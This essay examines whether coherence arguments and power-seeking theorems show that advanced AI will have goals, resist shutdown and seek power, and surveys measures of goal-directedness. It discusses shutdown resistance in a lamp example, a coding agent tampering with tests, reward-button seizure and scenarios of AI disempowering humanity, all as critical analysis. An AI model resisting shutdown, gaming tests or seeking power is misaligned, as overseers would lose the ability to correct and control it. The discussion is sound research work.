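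The commenter with the two-part form accepted Yudkowsky's argument as a valid way to fill the blank, and defended the title of Shah's post, which says that coherence arguments don't entail goal-directed behaviour. Another commenter replied that "coherence arguments" covers a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, and that critics keep defining it narrowly to make it easy to attack. The defender of the title answered that Yudkowsky's argument combines two claims. One is that developers will keep training AI on long tasks in ways that select for systems good at steering towards outcomes. The other is that such systems, if effective enough, will act like utility maximizers with consistent preferences. In this commenter's view, only the second is what people have always meant by a coherence argument. The first is a prediction about what developers will do. Developers already train AI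 on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests.

The theorems and the prediction about training need different evidence. Anyone can check a theorem on paper, but the prediction could be false even if every theorem is correct, because it assumes that the training environment grades later outcomes. Developers can also grade the steps, for example by penalising an agent that edits the tests even when the final code works. This training strengthens rules about conduct.

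Shah's view moved partway towards Yudkowsky's long before this exchange. When he wrote the post, he doubted that anyone would reach general AI just by scaling up reinforcement learning with neural networks. About a year later he thought this was more likely, and so he also thought powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed. He still didn't think it was clear that such training leads to goal-directed systems.

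The AI researcher Alex Turner gave a reason for that doubt in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, which is different from giving the system a goal of getting reward. Turner imagines people rewarding an AI for putting trash in a bin. The AI may learn something like "if there is trash in front of me, grab it", because that computation ran just before the reward.

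The formula shows part of his point, because the score only multiplies what the AI already does. If the AI never tries an action, p is zero, and so is the push towards that action, however high it would have scored. An AI that never seized the reward button during training gets no push towards seizing it. So an AI trained on outcomes may have a large set of habits that worked well in training, without wanting those outcomes or any others.

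Turner's argument leaves one part of Yudkowsky's intact, which is that training will tend to remove circular behavior that lowers the score, whether the AI has goals or habits. But the trained AI could have just an efficient set of habits, so the claim that it cares about the state of the world would need further support.

Since then, people have argued about how close current training comes to producing reward maximizers. Another commenter under Shah's post said that developers are now training AI to approximately maximize reward, and that the post doesn't deny the danger of such systems. Shah did treat systems that explicitly maximize reward as a special case with dangers of its own, such as taking control of whatever delivers the reward. Turner would answer that using reward in training isn't enough to produce a reward maximizer.

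In a separate discussion of what today's models want, one participant thought that they mostly try to carry out the current instruction. The participant reasoned that a model that liked finishing tasks for its own sake would look for more tasks, and models don't. A researcher answered that in tests, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown preferences that extend beyond the current task.

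Training on long tasks supports the claim that AI will be long-range within a project. A project that takes weeks requires thousands of actions that all serve the same result, so it seems that anything able to finish it must behave much like an agent with that result as its goal. But this applies to a single run of the model, together with its instructions, notes and tools. A company could start a thousand runs of the same network on a thousand different projects, and each run could be coherent and goal-representing even if the network had no aim that carried over between projects. Extending the claim to all of an AI's behaviour requires evidence that training also instils some aim that stays the same whatever the project.

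### Partly coherent agents become more coherent

Grace's 2021 essay accepts that some utility function fits the twitching robot, but argues that coherence can still tell us something about how AI will behave. An argument can give us reason to think some behaviour is more likely without ruling anything out. And a creature's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it really has, so an observer can't show that it is coherent by inventing a utility function that fits its behaviour.

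She illustrates the difference between behaviour and preferences with two parked cars. The couple in the first car are happy to sit and talk. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to settle their dispute eventually and drive off.

An AI can be in the same position as the second couple. She imagines an assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for less than you had at $5. An observer could say the assistant enjoys talking to the salesman. But suppose it just wants you to have a good membership and keep your money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next. Then its own preferences give it a reason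 to change how it chooses.

Pressure towards coherence can reach an AI in three ways. The AI may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it. The makers may act even if the AI has no internal conflict. For example, if you refuse to pay more than $13 for a red ball and your AI pays $15 because it's Tuesday, you have a reason to fix it, even if the purchase fits the AI's own values.

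Grace also argues that these corrections will usually make an AI more goal-directed in the ordinary sense, rather than turn it into something like the twitching robot. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated such as riding dolphins. It will also waste less effort, much as a company gets more done under one chief executive than when it rotates through three, one expanding into textiles and the next cutting everything outside the core business.

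The premise supports goal-directedness in the consistent sense and, because consistent agents waste less, in the goal-predicted sense too. It doesn't give an AI wider aims, so the corrected assistant will be better at buying gym memberships but will still have no preference about who owns the gym.

Ngo replied that he didn't know what it would mean for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer in Grace's sense. Her argument needs preferences that exist inside the agent and differ from its behaviour, but her closest definition, in a footnote, is roughly tendencies to favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which again describes behaviour. He compared utility to health points in a computer game, which measure how much damage a character can take before dying. Someone could prove that having more health points is always better in certain games, but this wouldn't tell us what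 a real person's health points are, even though real people also die if they take enough damage.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo liked the comparison but drew the opposite lesson. He argued that if someone proved that doctors could best sort casualties by giving each patient a number that falls with injury and means death at zero, that would be a big advance, even if nobody had defined "injury". Ngo agreed that this might help, but he would worry about a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because health points don't describe cells, tissues or digestion. Similarly, he thinks we need to understand how concepts, instincts and desires work together in a mind, and that talking about utility hides how little we know about this.

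Ngo's objection is strongest against predicting that an AI will correct itself, because that requires an account of what there is to correct. Predictions based on the other two pressures need less theory, because the owner of the gym assistant can see that she is paying too much, and a rival firm whose assistant doesn't overpay will have more money left.

Shah replied that Grace had defended a step he didn't dispute. He was challenging the step from "this system is superintelligent" to "this system cares about things", which he found plausible but not obvious. He thought it questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything. Grace answered that a system *weakly* has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She argued that coherence pressure might turn weak goals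 into strong ones. Shah agreed that this argument makes sense, but said the weakest step was the one from intelligence to weak goals.

Grace pictures a force pulling systems up a gradient of goal-directedness. The force is probably absent at the very bottom, and nobody knows how strong it is elsewhere. It might be substantial as soon as a system has any goals, or weak until the system is almost a perfect maximizer. Her summary for AI Impacts, which Shah approved, predicts this pressure only "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". So this premise can't by itself explain why an AI would have goals about outcomes. Buyers, training or something else must give the AI its first preferences about them.

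The force may often be weak. Grace notes that humans still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though she adds that engineers can sometimes achieve quickly what evolution achieved slowly or not at all. An AI can also patch a single weakness without reforming its preferences. For example, the gym assistant could limit itself to one membership change a month.

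What makes people more capable also tends to differ from what makes them more coherent. People become more capable by earning money, making powerful friends and taking courses. To become more coherent, they might go for long walks and think about what they really want. They have limited time to divide between the two, and an AI with limited computing power would face the same trade-off. Defenders of the premise reply that coherence only means not working against your own goals, and that successful people mostly manage this when they pursue something definite, such as money.

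Competition selects for coherence most strongly where an agent's influence depends on the resources that incoherence wastes. In a classroom stock market game, some teenagers might not care about ending up with the most pretend money and trade only to make the prices show funny numbers. They will leave easy profits for others and soon run out of money, so players who trade consistently will come to dominate the market. But the losing players still don't want money, and we can't tell from the game what the winners want it for. An AI that a company pays for and repairs is in a different position, because it can waste resources for as long as the company tolerates it.

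### Arbitrary preferences are too complex

The remaining premise is that nobody could build an AI with the strange preferences over histories that make the trivial reading true, and no training process would produce one. Physical limits rule out most policies but still allow some that pursue nothing, such as the twitching robot's (section 3).

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about learning. It would be hard to build an AI that understood mathematics in general but believed that 2 + 2 = 5, because the false belief would clash with everything else it knew. A single bizarre preference might be similarly hard to maintain in an otherwise sensible mind. Shah replied that the comparison is about beliefs, and that consistent beliefs don't by themselves give a mind a goal.

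Simplicity doesn't favour goals about outcomes over rules of conduct, since in a maze the rule "keep a hand on the wall" is shorter than a map. The complexity premise is therefore substantive, but it doesn't show that the AI will have goals about outcomes.

In a more careful version of the argument, defenders point out that people who hope for an AI that is helpful and also obeys rules seldom write down how it should weigh one against the other. Anyone who tried to specify the trade-off for every case might find that the preferences they had in mind were very complicated, and so unlikely to emerge from training. This is a fair challenge, but goals about the physical world can be complicated too. Winning at chess is a simple goal for a program because its programmers supplied the board and the rules. Nobody knows how to build an AI that maximizes the amount of diamond in the universe, and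 such an AI would have to work out what counts as diamond in whatever terms it uses to understand the world.

Shah accepts a conditional form of the premise. If an AI calculates with an explicit utility function, that function must be fairly simple, and simple functions are especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. This supports the goal-representing sense, but only for AI that works this way. When Grace's essay appeared, Shah similarly said that the argument for coherence works for agents that care about simple things, but that anyone who makes it has already assumed goal-directedness.

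Experiments could show which kind of simplicity training favours. Researchers could train many networks only in mazes where following the wall and heading for the exit produce the same moves, and then move the exit to the central room. If nearly all the networks went to the new exit, that would be some evidence that training tends to produce goals even when a rule about conduct would have scored just as well.

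## Check the step from having goals to seeking power

Training fills the blank in the commenter's argument if it gives an AI goals about future outcomes. The argument's other line, that such an AI will seek dangerous means once it is competent enough, still needs support. Writers on AI risk usually defend it with *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

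### Three claims about power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of the thesis in 2012. He said that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the inference needs a defence, and that even its conclusion is too weak to support a forecast of catastrophe. He separates three claims:

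1. *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does pursue money modestly, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. Few people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because the idea doesn't appeal to most people.

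An argument that power is useful, such as Omohundro's about the chess robot, therefore supports only Goal Realization. To establish Goal Pursuit, we would also need to know what else the robot cares about, just as we needed to know how much the coding agent minded tampering to predict whether it would tamper. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires a reason to think that nothing the AI cares about would stop it short of taking over. Hardly anyone disputes Goal Realization, so a reader who accepts it can easily feel they have accepted the whole argument.

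Some writers argue for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit from misalignment, which roughly means having goals that people don't want an AI to have. They claim that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that an AI would be misaligned if it cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea, but nobody should expect it to overthrow governments. The second premise is true only of an AI that puts far too little weight on human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs everything we would lose. For the coding agent, the penalty for tampering would have to be tiny or the value of passing the tests enormous.

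Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But these were very simple systems, and he expects broadly trained ones to make fewer such mistakes. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise what people would object to, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent trained on results would do, because an agent can recognise a rule and still break it.

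### What "most" means in the power-seeking theorem

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI will seek power. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), which Shah co-wrote. They study agents in a world with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They define a state's power as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck forever in one state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose between two states gets 2/3, because it picks the better one.

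"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to stay on and keep options open. A small example can illustrate the special meaning of "most" here.

Imagine an AI that controls a lamp. It first chooses whether to let someone switch it off. If it does, the lamp ends up dark. If it stays on, it presses one of three buttons, and the lamp ends up red, green or blue. If the reward is 3 for dark, 2 for red, 1 for green and 0 for blue, the AI's best policy is to let itself be switched off.

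The same four rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The dark lamp gets the 3 in 6 of them, and one of the colours gets it in the other 18, so staying on is best in three times as many arrangements. This is because, in any arrangement where switching off is best, swapping the reward for dark with the reward for red, green or blue makes staying on best. Each arrangement that favours switching off therefore has three partners that favour staying on.

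Turner and colleagues say that one option beats another for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the first option as favour the second. Ties are possible, for example when all four states have the same reward and no version favours either option. The result holds for every reward function, so nobody has to estimate how likely each one is.

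The proof needs the world to have a symmetry in which, roughly, the futures available after one move include a relabelled copy of those available after the other. This is common where one move ends the game. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other positions. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, though few resemble the game's real score.

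This is a strong result about arrangements of rewards, but "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" lists several limits on what it implies for real AI. Some shuffled versions of a reward function may be more likely to arise than others. Designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Real systems also rarely learn optimal policies, and the paper's results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

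Their result is not true by definition either. In one of their examples, an opening move that keeps three end states within reach gives more power than one that keeps only two of them, with an average best reward of 3/4 rather than 2/3. But the move that gives less power is optimal two times out of three, because the other is a detour.

Turner later showed that the counting argument doesn't require a competent agent. An agent that always chose the *worst* option by its reward function would also stay on in 18 of the 24 arrangements, because the dark lamp gets the lowest number in only 6. The tendency comes from the number of options, so the theorem gives no reason to think that intelligence creates it.

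### What the lamp-controlling AI cares about

Suppose we know nothing about what the AI wants, and give the four end states independent random utilities between 0 and 1. Each state is equally likely to have the highest utility, and three of the four require the AI to stay on. Staying on is therefore best with probability 3/4.

The answer changes if the AI cares about its actions. Suppose switching it off only cuts its connection to the lamp, so it can still press the buttons but they do nothing. It then has six possible sequences of actions, because it can choose "off" or "on" and then press any of the three buttons. If each sequence has its own random utility, the best one is as likely to begin with "off" as with "on", so the probability that staying on is best falls to 1/2.

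If the AI presses buttons several times, and each press sets the lamp's colour, a third possibility becomes distinct from these two. The AI might care about the whole series of colours it sees. With two presses, staying on allows nine series of colours, while being off allows only "dark, dark". The table shows the probability that staying on is best.

| What has random utility | 1 press | 2 presses | 10 presses |
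|---|---|---|---|
| The final colour | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| The series of colours seen | 3/4 | 9/10 | over 99.99% |
| The series of actions | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Turner found the same pattern in 2021 with an agent that flips pixels in a picture it watches through a webcam. The incentive to stay on was strongest when utility depended on everything the agent saw, moderate when it depended on states, and absent when it depended on the full record of actions and observations. He concluded that an agent with random utilities over its own actions will tend to appear to twitch at random, like Shah's robot.

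The probability of 1/2 depends on the disconnected AI still being able to press buttons. If switching it off stopped it altogether, then with one press there would be one sequence after "off" and three after "on", and the probability would be 3/4 again. So the argument from goals to power also depends on how we decide which outcomes count as different, the problem discussed in section 3.

Where an agent does care about later states, the effect can show up in practice. One of Turner's readers described an experiment with chess programs that looked ahead but scored the positions they found at random. Programs that looked further ahead beat those that looked less far, apparently because they favoured moves that gave their pieces more freedom. A program that looked only one move ahead would not favour such moves, because each move would lead to just one random score.

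### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem is about a different claim from the one the argument needs. Writers on AI risk normally bring in resistance to shutdown to explain why we couldn't just switch off an AI that was trying to disempower us. That explanation matters only if we already have reason to expect the AI to try to disempower us. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who care enough about the long run will tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but they don't prove it.

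Thorstad considers two ways to support the conjecture. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, partly so that people can't use them to close those options. Thorstad replies that an AI, like a person, might value its options but not enough to cause a catastrophe. The second starts from the proof that agents tend to seek power. But Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want power in this sense to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. We can't tell whether its success would harm us until we know its goals.

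This objection is right about the theorem. An AI that resists shutdown is already a problem for its owners, but the AI with the lamp could resist shutdown and then only turn the lamp green.

His second objection is that, if the theorem did identify a threat, there would be an easy fix. We could replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, which an agent can never leave but where it can move freely among a great many harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal to go there. With 97 dreams and three lamp colours, random utilities would make a dream the best outcome 97% of the time.

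Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible answers. They could accept that most AI systems would go to Dreamland, and then we can remove the threat by telling AI about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated AI would see that the dreams are all much alike and value them similarly. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but it gives up on counting outcomes without knowing what the AI cares about, which the theorem was supposed to let us do. If 97 similar dreams should count as roughly one outcome, we also have to ask whether red, green and blue should count as three, and only facts about what the AI cares about could settle that.

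His third objection is that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about what the agent will do. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the four numbers, helping her has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 arrangements. If we count arrangements as in the argument for keeping the lamp on, he would commit a crime in the other 18. But the real Thorstad is law-abiding because of his upbringing and his capacity to learn from it, so the count doesn't show that he is lucky to be that way. Adding more possible crimes to the list would barely change his chance of committing one.

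Similarly, Thorstad argues that a superintelligent AI with decent training could reliably conclude that it would be better to shut itself down than to disempower humanity, however many ways there were to do the latter. This shows that a shuffled reward function is evidence about a particular AI only if training could easily have produced that function. But his comparison works only if training shapes an AI's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes people's. An AI might learn that people object to its plans without coming to share the objection. We can't learn how often training goes wrong in that way from either the theorem or the story about the old lady.

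Turner himself went further in 2023, when he added a note to his 2021 analysis of utility over histories calling it technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment. His reason was that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal, which is the point of his essay on reward (section 5).

### What Gallow and Tarsney found

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that some goals are instrumentally convergent, but that power is not among them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that a superintelligent agent may tend to keep its options open, but argues that disempowering humans could close some of them, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that we can't predict dangerous power-seeking without more substantive assumptions about what the AI is like and what it wants.

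In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof. Earlier theorems assumed, for instance, that the agent adds up rewards over time, and he tries to supply a proof that assumes less.

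Tarsney considers an expected utility maximizer with random utilities. No outcome is more likely than any other to be its favourite, no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. It chooses between two options, each leading to a set of lotteries. He defines four ways in which one option could give more power than the other, and works out how often the agent will choose the option that gives more power.

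| The more powerful option offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in any direction | With probability 1 |
| Every lottery the other offers, and more, after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| The same with room to shift the probabilities in any direction, after relabelling | More than half the time |

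Suppose the AI with the lamp gets a fourth button that leaves the lamp dark. Staying on now offers everything that switching off does, plus three colours. If its utilities are random, one of the colours is best with probability 3/4, and the AI stays on. Otherwise dark is best and the two options tie, so it picks at random. Overall, it stays on with probability 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. Tarsney makes a similar argument about survival in general, that an agent that stays alive can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death.

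Gallow points out that "power" has a trivial reading too. If it means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and with no downside, having it is useful by definition. Tarsney admits that some of his results are elementary, but argues that they still have content. They imply that an agent will accept a risk of a bad outcome, if it is small enough, to gain power of the kind in the table's second row. His definitions also cover more specific means, such as survival and information. Free information never removes an option, since the agent can always ignore it.

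The table's conditions are hard to meet, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can both compare every pair of options and predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose there are four prizes. One ticket lets you remove a prize of your choice and gives you an equal chance of each of the other three. Another lets you pick a prize and gives you a 1/2 chance of winning it and a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

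Someone who would be happy with any prize but one should remove that prize, since this guarantees a good result, while the other ticket gives a good result only 5/6 of the time. Someone who wants just one prize should make it the favourite, which gives them a 1/2 chance of winning it instead of 1/3. Neither ticket gives more power in general, so we can't predict which one an agent will take without knowing something about its tastes.

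The difficulty mostly disappears if an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximizer would have reason to seek such power, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to give up a great deal to try. But if future AI systems operate in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for absolute power and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may tell us relatively little about what they will do. A forecaster who relies on instrumental convergence therefore has to say which kind of world they expect.

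Tarsney's results come closer to Goal Pursuit than Turner's, because they describe what agents will choose. But they apply only to agents with random goals, and he says he hasn't given any reason to think real AI will have such goals. He says a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough to worry about. That is true if 50/50 is a fair estimate for the AI people actually build, but a proof about random goals can't establish that estimate. He also considers an AI that dislikes seeking power for its own sake. If we know nothing about its preferences, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so the two should roughly cancel out. Developers who train an aversion into an AI would upset that balance.

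Even an agent that seeks power need not disempower anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so meek that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. To get from these results to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, one would have to argue that an AI's aims will conflict with ours on a large scale, and that the AI will consider seizing control worthwhile.

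## Use a measure that can come out negative

Tarsney gave his agents random goals because he was reasoning about AI that nobody has built. A tester can look for an existing AI's goals directly, but the search is informative only if the tester could conclude that the AI has none. That can't happen if the tester may choose a utility function after seeing what the AI did. Researchers have proposed several measures that can give a negative result. Most of them test whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than some rival description does, which is the goal-predicted sense of "goal-directed".

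### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting a system. The first treats it as a device, which reacts to what is in front of it. The second treats it as an agent, which has a goal and takes the best route to it, but sometimes makes mistakes. The observer starts by giving each description a probability of 1/2, then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the one that made the observed moves more likely.

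The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and the system can move up, down, left or right. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on which of six kinds of cell it is facing. An agent can have one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

| What the system did | Probability of "device" | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 1.00 | 0.00 |
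| Turned whenever it met a wall | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The probabilities are rounded. For the system that went straight to a balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description.

The system that ran in circles was classified as a device because none of the four goals explains circling. An observer who had added the goal "keep going round this block of cells" could have classified it as an agent. Orseau and colleagues also discuss a version that allows every goal and every device a computer could simulate. The verdict then depends on how heavily the observer penalises complicated descriptions. They warn that with one way of setting the penalties everything may look like an agent, and suggest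 penalising goals more to correct this.

Another run shows how much the list of goals matters. The system set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description predicts this path far better if an agent has to keep one goal throughout, but the agent description predicts it far better if an agent may occasionally change its goal. Each change lowers the probability that the agent description gives to the path. Without that penalty, an observer could explain any path by supposing a new goal at every step.

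A system can count as an agent on this test without planning anything. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its policy network, which suggests moves, plays well without search, just by reacting to the board. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

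Assigning probability 1/4 to each possible move would have predicted the random mover's 100 moves better than either description did. The test gave the mover a 92% probability of being a device only because there was no third option.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random guessing, so a random mover gets a score of zero. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy is a measure of randomness. In their main example, a mouse smells cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The method has four steps:

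1. Choose the decisions to explain and the facts that a goal may be about. Here these are the mouse's move and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Choose a utility function over those facts, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
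4. Find which of these behaviours predicts the mouse's moves best, and subtract the score of a uniform guess.

For a single decision, the behaviours in step 3 have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′, s))

where *s* is the situation, *d* is an option, EU(d, s) is its expected utility in that situation, and the sum runs over all the options *d′*. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. The score is then

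MEG = max over β of E[ ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ]

where *n* is the number of options and E is the average over what the system really does. For a series of decisions, the formula adds up the differences.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to β = ln 3, or about 1.1. The average logarithm of that prediction is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. For a uniform guess, it is ln 0.5 = −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.368 nats per decision, where a nat is a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 18 of 20 trials, the 90% prediction makes its moves about 1,600 times as likely as a uniform guess does.

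| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The table is symmetrical because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as unlikely to do so by accident as one that always finds it. The score therefore never falls below zero, and a negative result is a score of zero. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

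A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so by this measure a mouse can't be goal-directed towards tomorrow's sunrise. Rajcic and Søgaard think cases like this expose a confusion between having a goal and being able to reach it. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that doesn't. In another of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it moves. So a score of zero can mean either that the system lacks the goal or that the test gave it no chance to show the goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

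### The robot that always twitches left

A robot that always twitches left, wherever the cheese is, would get the cheese half the time in the mouse's place, so its score for wanting cheese is zero. But the tester could also allow utility functions over the robot's own movements, including one that gives 1 to a left twitch and 0 to a right twitch. With a very large β, that function predicts every twitch, and the robot gets the maximum score of 0.69, the same as a mouse that always finds the cheese.

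Shah's construction gives any fixed policy a utility function that it maximizes, so if the tester allows every utility function over situations and actions, the score depends only on how random the policy's choices are. A coin-flipper still scores zero, but only because its choices are unpredictable. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

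The method uses whichever allowed goal fits best, so adding goals to the list can raise the score but never lower it. This makes it easy to inflate the score by accident. Suppose an observer sees the robot from section 3 twitch left, right, left, and then proposes that this sequence was its goal. That goal predicts all three twitches perfectly and seems to earn 3 × 0.693 = 2.08 nats. But if the observer had divided their confidence evenly beforehand among goals matching all eight possible sequences, they would have given this one a probability of 1/8, the same as coin-flipping gives it. The twitches are therefore no evidence of a goal. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over their four goals in roughly this way instead of picking the best one. MacDermott and colleagues mention another option, a penalty for complicated utility functions.

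A tester who uses the best-fitting goal must therefore fix the allowed class of goals before looking at the data. The class must also exclude some goals, because fixing it in advance doesn't help if it contains every utility function.

The score also depends on how broad the goal is and which class of goals is considered. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a small grid world where the system has to reach a goal area without being blown over a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the best possible policy scored 37.8 nats for pursuing it. When the goal covered two, three or four squares, the scores were between about 17 and 21, because more policies would reach a larger target anyway. When an algorithm instead searched for a utility function that fitted the same behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35 for every size of target. The policy always went to the nearest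 goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one described it better.

### Behaviour that a random goal would produce

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a different comparison. They imagine two ways of generating a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is best, or nearly best, for it. Their score for a policy is

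G = (probability of getting it from a random reward function) / (probability of getting it by picking a policy at random)

A score of 1 is neutral, a higher score counts as evidence of goal-directedness, and a score near 0 counts against it.

For example, suppose a robot lives in two rooms, A and B, and can stay or switch rooms at each step. It has four possible policies, so each has a probability of 1/4 if one is picked at random. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. The policy "stay in A, leave B" is best half the time, so it scores (1/2) / (1/4) = 2. The policy of switching rooms at every step scores 0, because it is never best when one room is better than the other.

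But suppose that each move (staying in A, staying in B, going from A to B, and going from B to A) has its own random reward. Switching back and forth forever is now sometimes best for a robot that cares about the distant future as much as the present.

| Policy | Score with rewards on rooms | Score with rewards on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, leave B | 2 | 1.42 |
| Stay in B, leave A | 2 | 1.42 |
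| Always switch | 0 | 1.17 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 |

The robot that always switches is now rated slightly goal-directed instead of clearly aimless, although its behaviour is the same. So here too, whether a system counts as goal-directed depends on what its goals are allowed to be about. The reward functions also have to be a fair sample of the goals a real system might have. Thorstad challenged this assumption when other writers relied on it to predict power-seeking by counting goals.

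Nobody can list every policy of a realistic system, so Xu and Rivera estimate the score. They generate many policies in both ways, train a classifier to predict which way produced each one, and convert its probability into a score. If the classifier gives a 75% probability that a policy came from a reward function, the score is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. In random worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether a policy stayed put. Policies that came from reward functions stayed put less often and kept more states within reach, as one would expect from the power-seeking theorem. In less orderly worlds, the best policies for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so the classifier had little to detect.

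Xu and Rivera also wanted to detect far-sighted goals, which matter more for arguments about AI risk. They used *sparse* reward functions, which reward only a few states or moves, reasoning that a system has to plan several steps ahead to reach a rare reward. In the small worlds, their classifiers couldn't distinguish policies with sparse goals from those with ordinary ones.

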